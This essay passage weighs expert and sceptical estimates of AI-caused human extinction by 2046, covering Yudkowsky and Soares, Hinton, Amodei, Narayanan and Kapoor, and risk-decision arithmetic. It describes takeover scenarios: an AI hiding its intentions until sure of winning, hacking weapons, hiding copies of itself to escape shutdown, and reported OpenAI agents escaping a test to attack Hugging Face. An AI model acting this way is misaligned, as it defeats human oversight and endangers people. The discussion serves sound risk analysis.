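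### Why Yudkowsky and Soares go much higher

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, think they have such a reason. The main claim of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone will die. They don't say when. To get a 20-year figure from the book, one has to multiply by the chance that somebody builds superintelligence by 2046, which Yudkowsky and Soares hope to reduce through an international ban.

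Yudkowsky and Soares are so confident partly because they think training is very unlikely to produce an AI that cares about us. They compare training to evolution, which shaped people to pass on their genes. Our ancestors evolved a taste for sweet food because it contained energy, but their descendants invented sweeteners that contain none. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give an AI preferences that lead to good behaviour during training, but to something its makers never wanted once it has more options.

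They also think a superintelligence would certainly win. A person who plays chess against a top program can't predict its moves, but can predict that he will lose. Likewise, they say, we don't need to know how a superintelligence would kill us to know that it could.

Finally, they think we get only one try. Engineers usually learn from failures, but researchers can safely test their alignment methods only on AIs too weak to take over. The methods then have to work the first time on an AI strong enough to do so.

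Yudkowsky and Soares see survival as the end of a long chain of events, with extinction following if any link breaks, whereas a sceptic sees extinction as the end of a long chain of events, any of which might not happen. Neither description settles the probability, because long chains of successes are common when people know what they are doing. Dozens of things have to go right in a heart transplant, yet most patients now live for years. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the first patient, in 1967, lived for 18 days, and that surgeons improved because they could try again.

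Many people who accept the four premises are much less certain of the conclusion. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects us to lose control of superintelligence permanently if we build it without better alignment. Axios quotes him as saying that "most people could die", whereas Yudkowsky and Soares would say that everyone will. In 2023, he estimated that most humans would die in only half of the cases where AI took over.

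People also disagree about whether anyone will solve the alignment problem in time. Marks describes the industry's tentative plan as developing AI that can align its successors better than people can align today's systems. If each generation only has to supervise a slightly more capable one, the problem might never have to be solved all at once. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is hopeless, because we would already need to trust any AI clever enough to solve the problem.

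A third disagreement is about whether we would get warnings. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes Coxon as saying that "warning shots", such as the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, have made agreements to slow down more feasible. If AI becomes dangerous gradually, we may see several failed takeovers before one could succeed, and we could learn from them. If it becomes dangerous suddenly, or hides its intentions until it is sure of winning, we may get no such warning.

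Some invented numbers show how much these disagreements matter. Suppose there is an 85% chance of superintelligence by 2046.

| Given superintelligence by 2046 | Moderate view | Very pessimistic view |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment fails | 40% | 95% |
| Warnings don't lead people to stop it in time | 60% | 95% |
| It kills everyone before the deadline | 50% | 95% |
| **Overall risk, including the 85%** | **10%** | **73%** |

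The two people in this example agree about when superintelligence will arrive and what would have to go wrong. Their estimates differ by a factor of seven because one thinks each protection might well work and the other thinks it almost certainly won't. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's better-known calculation multiplies six steps in the same way.

### What the individual figures cover

Geoffrey Hinton has given a 10% estimate for almost exactly this question. *The Problem* quotes him as saying that, if he were advising governments, he would tell them there is a 10% chance that "these things will wipe out humanity in the next 20 years". He thought that was a reasonable number. In September 2026 he again told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction is a reasonable estimate. Press reports of his more familiar estimate of 10% to 20% give no deadline. His April 2024 estimate of more than 50% was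 for "the existential threat", which may include more than extinction.

Dario Amodei's figures cover much more than extinction. Axios reports that he puts the chance of "a catastrophic outcome" at 10% to 25%. That phrase could include terrorists using AI or a collapse that most people survive, so the range shouldn't be quoted as his estimate of extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that half of these catastrophes came from AI that people couldn't control, and that a quarter of those killed everyone. The chance of extinction by out-of-control AI would then be only about 1% to 3%. Nobody can compare Amodei's number with Hinton's unless Amodei gives his own fractions.

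Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, has put the risk at 70%. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* says this assumes no stronger regulation or coordinated slowdown. It attaches the same condition to Hubinger's figure, but the other reports quote Hubinger's post without it. If Williams thought a slowdown had an even chance of happening and would cut the risk to 10%, his overall estimate would be 40%.

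| Person | Figure | Reported outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years |
| Hinton | 10% | AI wipes out humanity | 20 years |
| Hinton | Over 50% | "The existential threat" | None reported |
| Amodei | 10% to 25% | A catastrophic outcome | None reported |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | AI destroys humanity | None reported |
| Williams | 70% | Extinction, without regulation or a slowdown | None clearly reported |
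| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom" | None reported |

Only Hubinger's estimate and Hinton's 10% have both a clear outcome and a clear deadline. They are also the lowest figures in the table, apart from the bottom of Amodei's range. An average of the column would therefore not be an expert estimate of the chance of extinction by 2046.

### Whether insiders exaggerate for gain

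AI companies may gain from frightening people, because a product that might destroy the world sounds powerful and therefore valuable. Axios reports that, according to critics, Anthropic and OpenAI want to raise their valuations and invite regulations that would protect them from smaller competitors. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned. The computer scientist Wendy Hall says in IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing".

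This is hard to believe of Coxon. According to Axios' *Scoop*, he left Anthropic after four months, giving up the first shares he would have received after six. He still has shares in OpenAI. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that when a Stanford professor later asked why he didn't give those up too, he replied "I like money, bro" and agreed that it was "blood money". This makes him look less selfless, but it doesn't suggest that he is lying. He has called for measures such as a temporary ban on improving AI models, which would probably make his OpenAI shares less valuable.

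However, Hubinger gave the 10% estimate, and he still works at Anthropic, so the shares Coxon lost don't show that Hubinger is sincere. There are other reasons to think he is. A company about to sell shares usually wouldn't want a senior researcher to say publicly that its work could kill everyone and that it has no plan to prevent this. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have given similar warnings for years without an AI product to sell. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. That claim is untested, but I see no particular reason to doubt him.

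People can be sincere and still be wrong. Many researchers choose to work on AI safety because they already think AI is dangerous, so it isn't surprising that the belief is common among them. Coxon, for example, read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, years before he trained a model. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport remembers a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was months away.

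Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that Coxon offered no documents or specific examples of negligence. That would be a serious problem if Coxon were accusing someone of a particular crime. But he says he revealed no secrets and only repeated in public what researchers say in private, and no internal email could show that the chance of extinction is 10%. Insiders know more than the rest of us about how quickly unreleased models are improving, so their warnings should count for more on whether AGI will arrive soon. They have no comparable advantage in judging whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, because none of them has seen one.

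## The case for a negligible probability

Few people who call the danger negligible say how small they think it is. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range forecasts, do give figures, typically a fraction of 1%. Yann LeCun instead has likened the risk to that of an asteroid strike and said that AI doom is far less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

The asteroid comparison implies a chance of about one in a million at most, but the nuclear comparison allows a much higher number. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the middle half of estimates on the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% to 40%. If one such war in 20 became a holocaust, the chance of a holocaust would be about 1% to 2%. If AI doom were ten times less likely than that, its chance would still be about one in a thousand.

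Sceptics also disagree about why the number is low. Some think there is no danger to avert. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* treats runaway superintelligence as a science-fiction plot that people have mistaken for a forecast. Others, including LeCun, think AI could be dangerous but expect people to deal with it in time. LeCun has proposed a design for AI that he thinks would be safe. If all safety research stopped, only the second group would have to raise their estimate.

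### Powerful technology spreads slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades and under human control. Their argument depends on separating four stages: researchers invent a method, such as the large language model; companies build products with it; people and firms start using the products; and society rearranges itself to make good use of them. The first stage can go very fast without speeding up the others much.

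Electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and reorganised the work. If AI followed the same schedule, counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, it would transform the economy around 2062.

Institutions are especially slow to adopt AI where mistakes could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple formulas that are decades old. Institutions have reason to be cautious. One hospital tool predicted sepsis well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for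 sepsis.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing, but think people can decide what to let it control. This matters for extinction because an AI's capabilities don't by themselves give it the power to kill everyone. Before anyone puts an AI in charge of a factory, it will have to do well at less important jobs. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible robs the shop, its owners will switch it off and redesign it.

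They also expect institutions to punish recklessness. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo has done better than Cruise, which lost its licence, and Uber, which had to sell its notoriously lax self-driving unit. Narayanan told Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that existential threats are a valid worry. But he thinks AI faces so many bottlenecks that its largest effects, good or bad, will take decades.

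The AI Futures Project, a group best known for a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself, replies that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, rather than the most careful. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, although few hospitals had formally adopted any such tool. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor cite another survey, in which only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The surveys evidently measured different things, but neither is much evidence about the chance of extinction, which doesn't require doctors to use AI widely.

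An AI may not need to spread through the economy to be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor think risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, not while they develop it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 came from one of OpenAI's own tests, and no customer had adopted them. A laboratory that uses AI to build better AI also faces few of the obstacles that slow a hospital's adoption of AI. Armed forces might adopt it quickly too, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and needs its own study.

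Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an AI can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. But a footnote to their 2025 guide acknowledges that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan expressed a similar reservation in a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology). An August 2026 essay, which he and Kapoor list in *At a glance*, reported from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. That is some evidence against an imminent leap, but not much about the next 20 years.

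If AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, the chance of extinction by 2046 might be as low as one in a thousand. The main remaining routes would be an escape from a laboratory and a military system. But Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome, so other outcomes could still be fairly likely. Someone who is 80% sure they are right, and puts the risk at 5% if they are wrong, should put the overall risk at about 1%.

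### People would have many chances to stop it

In *Enlightenment Now*, the psychologist Steven Pinker imagines a malevolent, all-powerful doomsday computer that nobody can tamper with, and advises against building one. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested in 2016 that if an AI tried to exterminate people, they would notice and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, though he worried mainly about misuse.

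Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) turn remarks like these into a more careful argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Before a superintelligence could kill everyone, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction, and fail to shut it down. Each step is a checkpoint where they could stop.

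The need for an automated economy is probably the hardest obstacle to overcome. Richards and colleagues point out that machines would have to take over mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories and laying internet cables before an AI could survive without humans. They expect this to take a long time, because robotics is advancing more slowly than software, which anyone can copy instantly. It would also be difficult to do in secret.

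The probability can be very small if an AI has to get past several checkpoints. If people have a 75% chance of stopping it at each of five checkpoints, it gets past all of them about one time in a thousand. At 90% each, it gets through once in 100,000 times, and at 94%, about once in a million.

But this calculation assumes that failure at one checkpoint doesn't make failure at the next more likely. A government that fears falling behind a rival may, for that one reason, build the AI, automate its factories, connect the AI to its weapons and hesitate to shut it down. If there is a 1% chance that a shared cause like this makes every checkpoint fail, the AI has at least a 1% chance of getting through, however many checkpoints there are.

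Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints that come after superintelligence are weak. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons facilities, and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to switch it off. They are more hopeful about stopping people from building one, but this requires developers to recognise that a system is dangerous and rivals to cooperate. When an open letter called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory paused. Their leaders agreed in September 2026 that it was time to slow down, which is more encouraging, although actually slowing down will be harder.

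This reply allows for a very capable AI. Even an AI that could break into every bank in the world would still need people or machines to mine copper. However, people might not stop to reassess the danger before the economy is fully automated. Companies would probably automate one mine or port at a time to save money, and nobody would vote on whether the economy should still need people.

In the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, the former OpenAI safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf says that very basic engineering practices could have "perfectly prevented" the Hugging Face attack. If she is right, this supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that controlling AI isn't particularly hard. But one of the world's leading AI companies didn't take these precautions, so a forecast has to allow for companies failing to prevent accidents that they could have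 prevented.

This argument could support an estimate of one in a thousand, allowing for some correlation between failures. This assumes that a dangerous AI has a 1% chance of getting past every checkpoint and, if it does, a 10% chance of killing everyone. An estimate of one in a million would require the checkpoints to fail almost independently, and nobody has shown that they do.

### AGI is a confused idea

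Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent. In their view, mice, humans and machines can't be placed on a single scale of intelligence. Humans are much more powerful than their ancestors because they have better tools and more knowledge, even though their brains have hardly changed. They see AI as another tool, so they would compare it with people who use AI, not with people working without it.

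They accept that this doesn't help the human in chess, where a person paired with a program can do little better than let the program decide. But they think few important tasks are like chess. In 2025 they predicted that AI wouldn't do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Getting someone to give money to charity wouldn't refute the second prediction, because people often give willingly.

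In reply, the AI Futures Project cites a tongue-in-cheek 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. Size isn't a single scale either, since a snake can be longer than a person but much thinner, yet a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. Similarly, we may not be able to say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew.

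The comparison with people who use AI is more useful, but it doesn't remove the danger. If more tasks turn out to be like chess, people working with AI will contribute less and less, until they are only watching. They can lose control this way even if nobody has agreed on what intelligence is.

Other critics think that people who talk of rogue AI are projecting human drives onto machines. Sinha (2026) wrote *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* after Coxon's resignation and a speech in which President Trump proposed renaming AI "super intelligence". Sinha wrote that such language distorts how people understand computers, and sees the same fault in the panic about rogue minds and in the utopian hype. Khlaaf thinks it suits OpenAI when people attribute intentions to its models, because this makes the models look powerful and takes the blame off the company.

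Richards and colleagues trace the mistake to a bad analogy with evolution, in which clever species naturally wipe out stupid ones. A counterexample is the Late Devonian mass extinction, which plants probably helped to cause by changing the atmosphere. About three quarters of species died out, and many were presumably more intelligent than plants.

These critics are right that a machine needn't have any urge to dominate, but the case for danger only requires a system that is good at achieving aims that conflict with ours. The plants that helped to kill most of the species on Earth had no urge to dominate either. Melanie Mitchell told *El País* in 2024 that she didn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about our values, such as the wrongness of killing all humans. This assumes that a machine would have something like a human conscience, which is the opposite mistake to assuming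 that it would want to dominate.

The day after Coxon resigned, Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, replied to Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10% and tried to make the discussion more concrete. He says that Hubinger is talking about one kind of program, which prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out, and repeats. Millions of programmers use agents like this to write code, and nobody worries that those agents will go rogue.

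According to Newport, the agents behind the summer's attacks differed in having hacking tools and language models without the usual safeguards. They also had few limits on what they could do and ran unsupervised for long periods, sometimes days. He compares giving such agents hacking tools to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI should stop developing these agents and would lose almost no revenue by doing so.

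Newport doesn't believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent "on their own", because the models' abilities are too uneven and limited. He gives no probability. He does expect the agents to cause serious harm, so his policy is closer to Coxon's than to that of most people who call extinction unlikely.

His argument has two gaps. Hubinger's estimate was about future superintelligence, so the limits of today's agents don't refute it. Even if language models can't become superintelligent on their own, somebody could combine them with something else or replace them in the next 20 years.

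The argument that AGI is as incoherent as a square circle shows only that an all-powerful mind is a bad description of what companies might build. The chance of AGI killing anyone would be zero if AGI really were incoherent, but a less than all-powerful AI could still be dangerous. Newport's version could support a low number if it were extended to every kind of AI. Someone who is 90% sure that nobody will build a superintelligence of any design by 2046, and who puts the risk at 10% if somebody does, should put the overall risk at 1% or more. This argument can't support an estimate much lower than that.

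### Predictions of doom have always failed

Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected the world to end on 22 October 1844. In 1910, some people feared that gas from the tail of Halley's Comet would poison everyone. In 1968, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but far fewer did. A 1960 article in *Science* gave 13 November 2026 as the date on which the world's population would become infinite if it kept growing according to a certain formula.

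People who predict disaster have been wrong so often that it is reasonable to discount the next prediction. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that hasn't happened yet, gives 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures. After 98 failed predictions of doom, the chance that the next one comes true is 1%, and after 998 it is 0.1%.

But nobody could have recorded a correct prediction of extinction. Imagine 1,000 planets that each face ten dangers, where each danger has a 10% chance of killing everyone on the planet. About 350 planets survive, and historians on every surviving planet find that all ten warnings were false alarms. They would find the same record if the dangers had been imaginary. This is survivorship bias, which occurs when we see only the cases that survived.

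Philosophers disagree about whether we can count our own survival as evidence that the dangers were small. Even if we can, it isn't very strong evidence in this example. Survival is certain on the safe planets and has a 35% chance on the dangerous ones, so it is only about three times as likely on a safe planet.

Survivorship bias doesn't explain the whole record of failed predictions of doom, though. Billions of people would have survived the famines Ehrlich predicted, so we would know if he had been right. We can also check some dangers afterwards. The gas in a comet's tail is far too thin to poison anyone, so the people who panicked about Halley's comet in 1910 were never in danger from it.

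Deciding which predictions to count is harder. If we include every religious prophecy, there are hundreds of failures, but we can learn little from them about warnings from people who study the technology in question. If we count only scientists' warnings that something they were building themselves could cause extinction, there are very few, and Laplace's formula gives a chance well above 1%. Humanity has survived for about 300,000 years, or 15,000 periods of 20 years, but that doesn't help much either, since AGI didn't exist in any of those periods.

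The AI Futures Project gives an example of a warning that people wrongly discounted. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described a dispute about the new coronavirus. One group extrapolated from its rapid spread and expected a pandemic. The other pointed out that very bad scenarios seldom happen, even if they couldn't say what would prevent this one. The second group's rule usually works, but it failed this time because the group gave too little weight to what was different about the case.

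People who worry about AI also have a mixed forecasting record. Narayanan and Kapoor call the technical predictions that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of their main opponents, made in 2021 "eerily accurate". But they say he was mostly wrong about how the technology would affect society, and he has conceded the point. They add that the widely predicted wave of AI election manipulation hadn't arrived by 2025. This suggests that the worriers' forecasts of what AI will be able to do deserve more weight than their forecasts of its effects.

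On its own, the record of failed predictions could support an estimate of about one in a hundred, or one in a thousand if we count a great many predictions. It can't support one in a million, because that would take about a million similar failures.

### Combining the arguments

A sceptic can rely on four arguments at once. Suppose each has a 90% chance of being enough on its own to rule out extinction by 2046, and the risk would be 10% if all four failed. If they fail independently, the chance that all four fail is one in 10,000, and the overall risk is one in 100,000.

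But rapid self-improvement could make these arguments fail together. AI might become dangerous inside a laboratory before institutions had time to adapt, and people might pass several checkpoints before they noticed. Uneven abilities would be less reassuring if the AI could fix its own weaknesses, and the record of past predictions would include no similar case. If there is a 5% chance of this by 2046, and a 20% chance that it would then kill everyone, the risk is at least 1%, however good the arguments are otherwise. To get down to one in a million, a sceptic would have to be almost certain that it won't happen or that people would survive it.

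## The view that no such number can be justified

Some people reject both 10% and one in a million because they think nobody has good grounds for either number. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) made the most detailed case for this view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

They don't mind researchers or companies making such estimates, but they don't want governments to act on them. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, owes those people a reason they could accept, and that a forecaster's number isn't enough. If the two of them announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for the evidence. They think a forecaster can persuade a doubter only by pointing to similar past cases, deducing the figure from an accepted theory, or asking for trust based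 on a good record. In their view, none of these works for extinction by AI.

### Past cases, theories and track records

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and the answer might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count as similar. Similar cases are harder to choose for political events. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock notes that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. People estimating the risk of extinction by AI have compared it to animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think we can learn from any of these whether somebody will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

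A good enough theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Sherlock Holmes put the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he had worked out that the man was searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Astronomers can similarly estimate the risk from asteroids. They extrapolate how often large impacts happen from thousands of small ones, and use data from nuclear tests to help calculate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide.

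Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power AGI needs by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain. That assumption is shaky, and knowing the computing power needed wouldn't show whether people would stay in control. Yann LeCun told The Hub (2023) that asking for safe human-level AI before anybody has invented it is like asking for safe turbojets in 1930. He meant this to be reassuring, but the comparison also supports the view that nobody can calculate the risk yet, because an engineer in 1930 couldn't have calculated how often jets would crash.

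Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgement, and their estimates differ by a factor of 100 or more. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons forecasters gave. One was that an AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster, and kill us by accident. Another was that it might look for resources in space and leave us alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but don't think it makes a forecaster's hunch any better than anyone else's.

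Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record is almost no evidence of skill at forecasting very rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G. F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. G also knows it but never reports less than 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. F is the better forecaster, but it would take about 100 million forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing this in their logarithmic scores, which depend on the logarithm of the probability each gave to what happened. With the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, it would take about a trillion.

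The numbers are so large because G's caution seldom matters. Suppose G's floor is ε, and the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only a fraction ε of the events fall below the floor, and on those F's logarithmic score is better by an amount of order ε. F's average advantage is therefore of order ε², which random variation in the scores easily hides. The number of forecasts needed to detect it grows as 1/ε⁴, which is 100 million when ε is 1%.

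However, the example makes the problem look harder than it is, because F and G forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, they would agree on 99% of them, and most of the effect of luck would cancel out. About 100,000 questions would then be enough, or about 1,000 if every event had a chance below 1%. It is even easier to distinguish a 10% chance from a fraction of 1%.

The more serious problem is that skill at forecasting one kind of event may not transfer to another. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that someone who is good at forecasting elections, including unlikely results, hasn't shown that she can forecast what a superintelligence would do, however many elections she forecasts. But they accept that a good record on AI milestones is evidence of skill at forecasting further milestones. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting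 site Metaculus, also argues that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can check who has been right about AI progress. Such a record would help us judge estimates of when AGI will arrive, but not of whether it would kill everyone.

### Guesses, models and an alien fleet

Geoffrey Hinton partly agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor. He told CNN that such estimates are wild guesses and added, according to Axios, that "they're just giving you their gut feeling." But he has also called 10% over 20 years a reasonable estimate. The two remarks are compatible if he thinks a guess can be reasonable without being a measurement. LeCun also calls any guess wild, but he can't be completely ignorant of the probability if he can rank it below that of a nuclear holocaust.

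In *Munk AI debate*, Steven Byrnes says that Melanie Mitchell seems to want a probability of extinction from a mathematical model already validated by data. Mitchell put it differently when The Hub interviewed her before the debate. She said that some AI researchers believe their own speculations too strongly, and that she couldn't possibly say what AI would be like in 500 years. But she was confident about the nearer future, because she thinks our institutions and technologies protect society against sudden shocks. That is an argument for a low probability, and it doesn't rest on a validated model either.

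Byrnes asks us to imagine that astronomers see a fleet of alien spaceships getting closer to Earth every year. Nobody could produce a validated model of what the aliens will do. He wouldn't want to say how likely they are to wipe us out, but he thinks "obviously negligible" is clearly wrong. The best model he can think of is based on species on Earth having sometimes wiped each other out. If that is good enough for the aliens, he says, it should be good enough for advanced AI, which he expects to have a lot in common with a new intelligent species.

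A commenter on his essay makes the same point about a meteor. If astronomers couldn't calculate its path until five years before a possible impact, all they could say before then is that they couldn't rule an impact out. People would still treat the meteor as an existential threat.

These examples show that we can't infer there is no danger from the lack of a model. They don't show that AI is like the fleet, because everybody in Byrnes's story can see the spaceships, whereas people disagree about whether anything comparable is coming in AI. If nobody could see any ships, the fleet would be like the landing that Narayanan and Kapoor announced without evidence, which we could reasonably ignore. Evidence can make a danger worth taking seriously even if nobody can convert it into a precise number, so the argument should be about what the evidence is.

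Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this, since they don't claim that the risk is negligible. They praise the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk for being blunt, although they strongly disagree with it. Governments could also start preparing for the fleet without agreeing on a number. But they would eventually have to decide how much to spend, and then it would matter whether the danger was closer to 1% or 50%.

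### Whether uncertainty is reassuring

The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023) that nobody can predict the long-term effects of a radical new technology. When printing began, no one foresaw the scientific revolution or the wars of religion. He recommends "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario, including extinction, is fairly unlikely. He also thinks that people who reason about the future at length tend to talk themselves into pessimism, because it's easier to describe how everything gets destroyed than how it holds together. He concludes that we should "take the plunge" and go ahead with AI.

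The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), where "MR" is Cowen's blog, *Marginal Revolution*. He summarises the fallacy as "we have no idea what will happen, therefore it will be fine". He then looks for a better version of the argument, testing three candidates on the hypothetical case of a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

One version is that hardly anything threatens to kill everyone, so we should assume that AI won't until somebody proves otherwise. Alexander replies that we can get whatever answer we like by choosing which past cases to count. None of about a hundred major inventions has killed humanity, which suggests a risk of about 0%. But he says that in about a dozen cases a more intelligent human species has wiped out the one before it, which suggests about 100%. The claim about species is doubtful, since some of the earlier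 ones may have evolved into the later ones, but he only needs it to show that inventions aren't the obvious comparison.

Another version is that extinction is only one of many possibilities. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries, or long dead, or they might want to buy uranium. If we list 100 possibilities, only one of which is that the aliens kill us, and treat them as equally likely, the chance of extinction is 1%. If we then think of another 100 harmless ones, it falls to 0.5%, although we have learned nothing about the aliens. Giving every step towards extinction an even chance is the reverse mistake.

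The last version is that we should treat anything unproven as impossible. Alexander compares this to the start of the coronavirus pandemic, when some doctors said there was no evidence that the virus could spread between people and took this as a reason not to worry, although nobody had yet done the studies.

Alexander's own estimate was 33%, so he thought humanity would probably survive. He complains that Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" could mean 33%, 5% or 1%. The phrase sounds like both an admission that the risk is real and a reason not to worry, but Cowen never says which number would justify both.

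Alexander is right about the fallacy but wrong that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it a probability of 50%, because three mutually exclusive outcomes can't each have a 50% chance. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* makes the general point better, arguing that if we were radically uncertain about AI's safety, the optimists should become more pessimistic and the pessimists more optimistic.

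Cowen also has an argument that doesn't depend on the fallacy. He thinks the period of slow technological change and American dominance is ending anyway, so we can't choose to keep things as they are. If America holds back, China may build the technology instead, and we would lose AI's help with other existential risks. He still supports work on alignment and has funded some of it. Comparing the options this way is reasonable, but it requires him to think that going ahead isn't much more dangerous than waiting, which is a judgement about probabilities even if he doesn't want to put numbers on them.

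### Making a decision with a range

One compromise is to give a range. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, but thinks a single average is misleading when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. He prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

Whether a range is precise enough depends on the decision. In the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, Aryeh Englander, who models AI risk, recommends first working out how high the probability would have to be to change what we do. The whole range may turn out to be on one side of that threshold.

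Suppose the extinction risk is between 0.1% and 10%, and a government could require six months of outside testing before companies use more powerful AI systems. The testing would remove a twentieth of the risk, but it would also delay new medicines, causing 200,000 deaths. A twentieth of 8 billion lives is 400 million, so the testing would save more lives on average than the delay would take if the risk is above 200,000 ÷ 400 million, or 0.05%. The whole range is above that, so the government should require the testing, and it needn't settle whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%.

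The ten-year halt from the earlier example is harder to judge. It would halve the risk but lead to 100 million deaths, so it breaks even if the risk is 2.5%, which is inside the range.

| Chance of extinction | Net lives saved by testing | Net lives saved by a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200,000 | −96 million |
| 1% | 3.8 million | −60 million |
| 2.5% | 9.8 million | 0 |
| 10% | 39.8 million | 300 million |

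Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies that suit a range of estimates, but they add that a policy should do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The testing fails this requirement because, if there is no risk, it leads to 200,000 deaths and saves nobody. Someone who rejects the testing for that reason is acting as if the chance of extinction were below 0.05%, whether or not she is willing to give a number. A commenter on their essay asks why policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high. He adds that uncertainty applies in both directions, so it's odd for them to be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk.

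People who hold this view argue that the burden of proof isn't equal, because anyone who wants to restrict others' freedom has to justify it. That is a sensible rule for who should argue first, but it doesn't make inaction neutral. A company that builds a superintelligence exposes everyone else to whatever risk there is, and people can reasonably object to that too.

Narayanan and Kapoor find it hard to avoid numbers themselves. Lina Khan, then head of America's Federal Trade Commission, called her views techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. They say 15% is about a thousand times too high for that label, which implies a limit of about 0.015%, or 1.2 million expected deaths.

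To decide on the halt, the government needs to know more than the two ends of the range. If every probability from 0.1% to 10% is equally plausible, the average is about 5%, and the halt is worthwhile. If the probabilities are instead spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that the risk is as likely to be between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%, the average is only about 2%, and the halt isn't worthwhile. A government that has to decide now and wants to minimise expected deaths needs the average, though Bates is right that it gives a poor picture of such a wide range.

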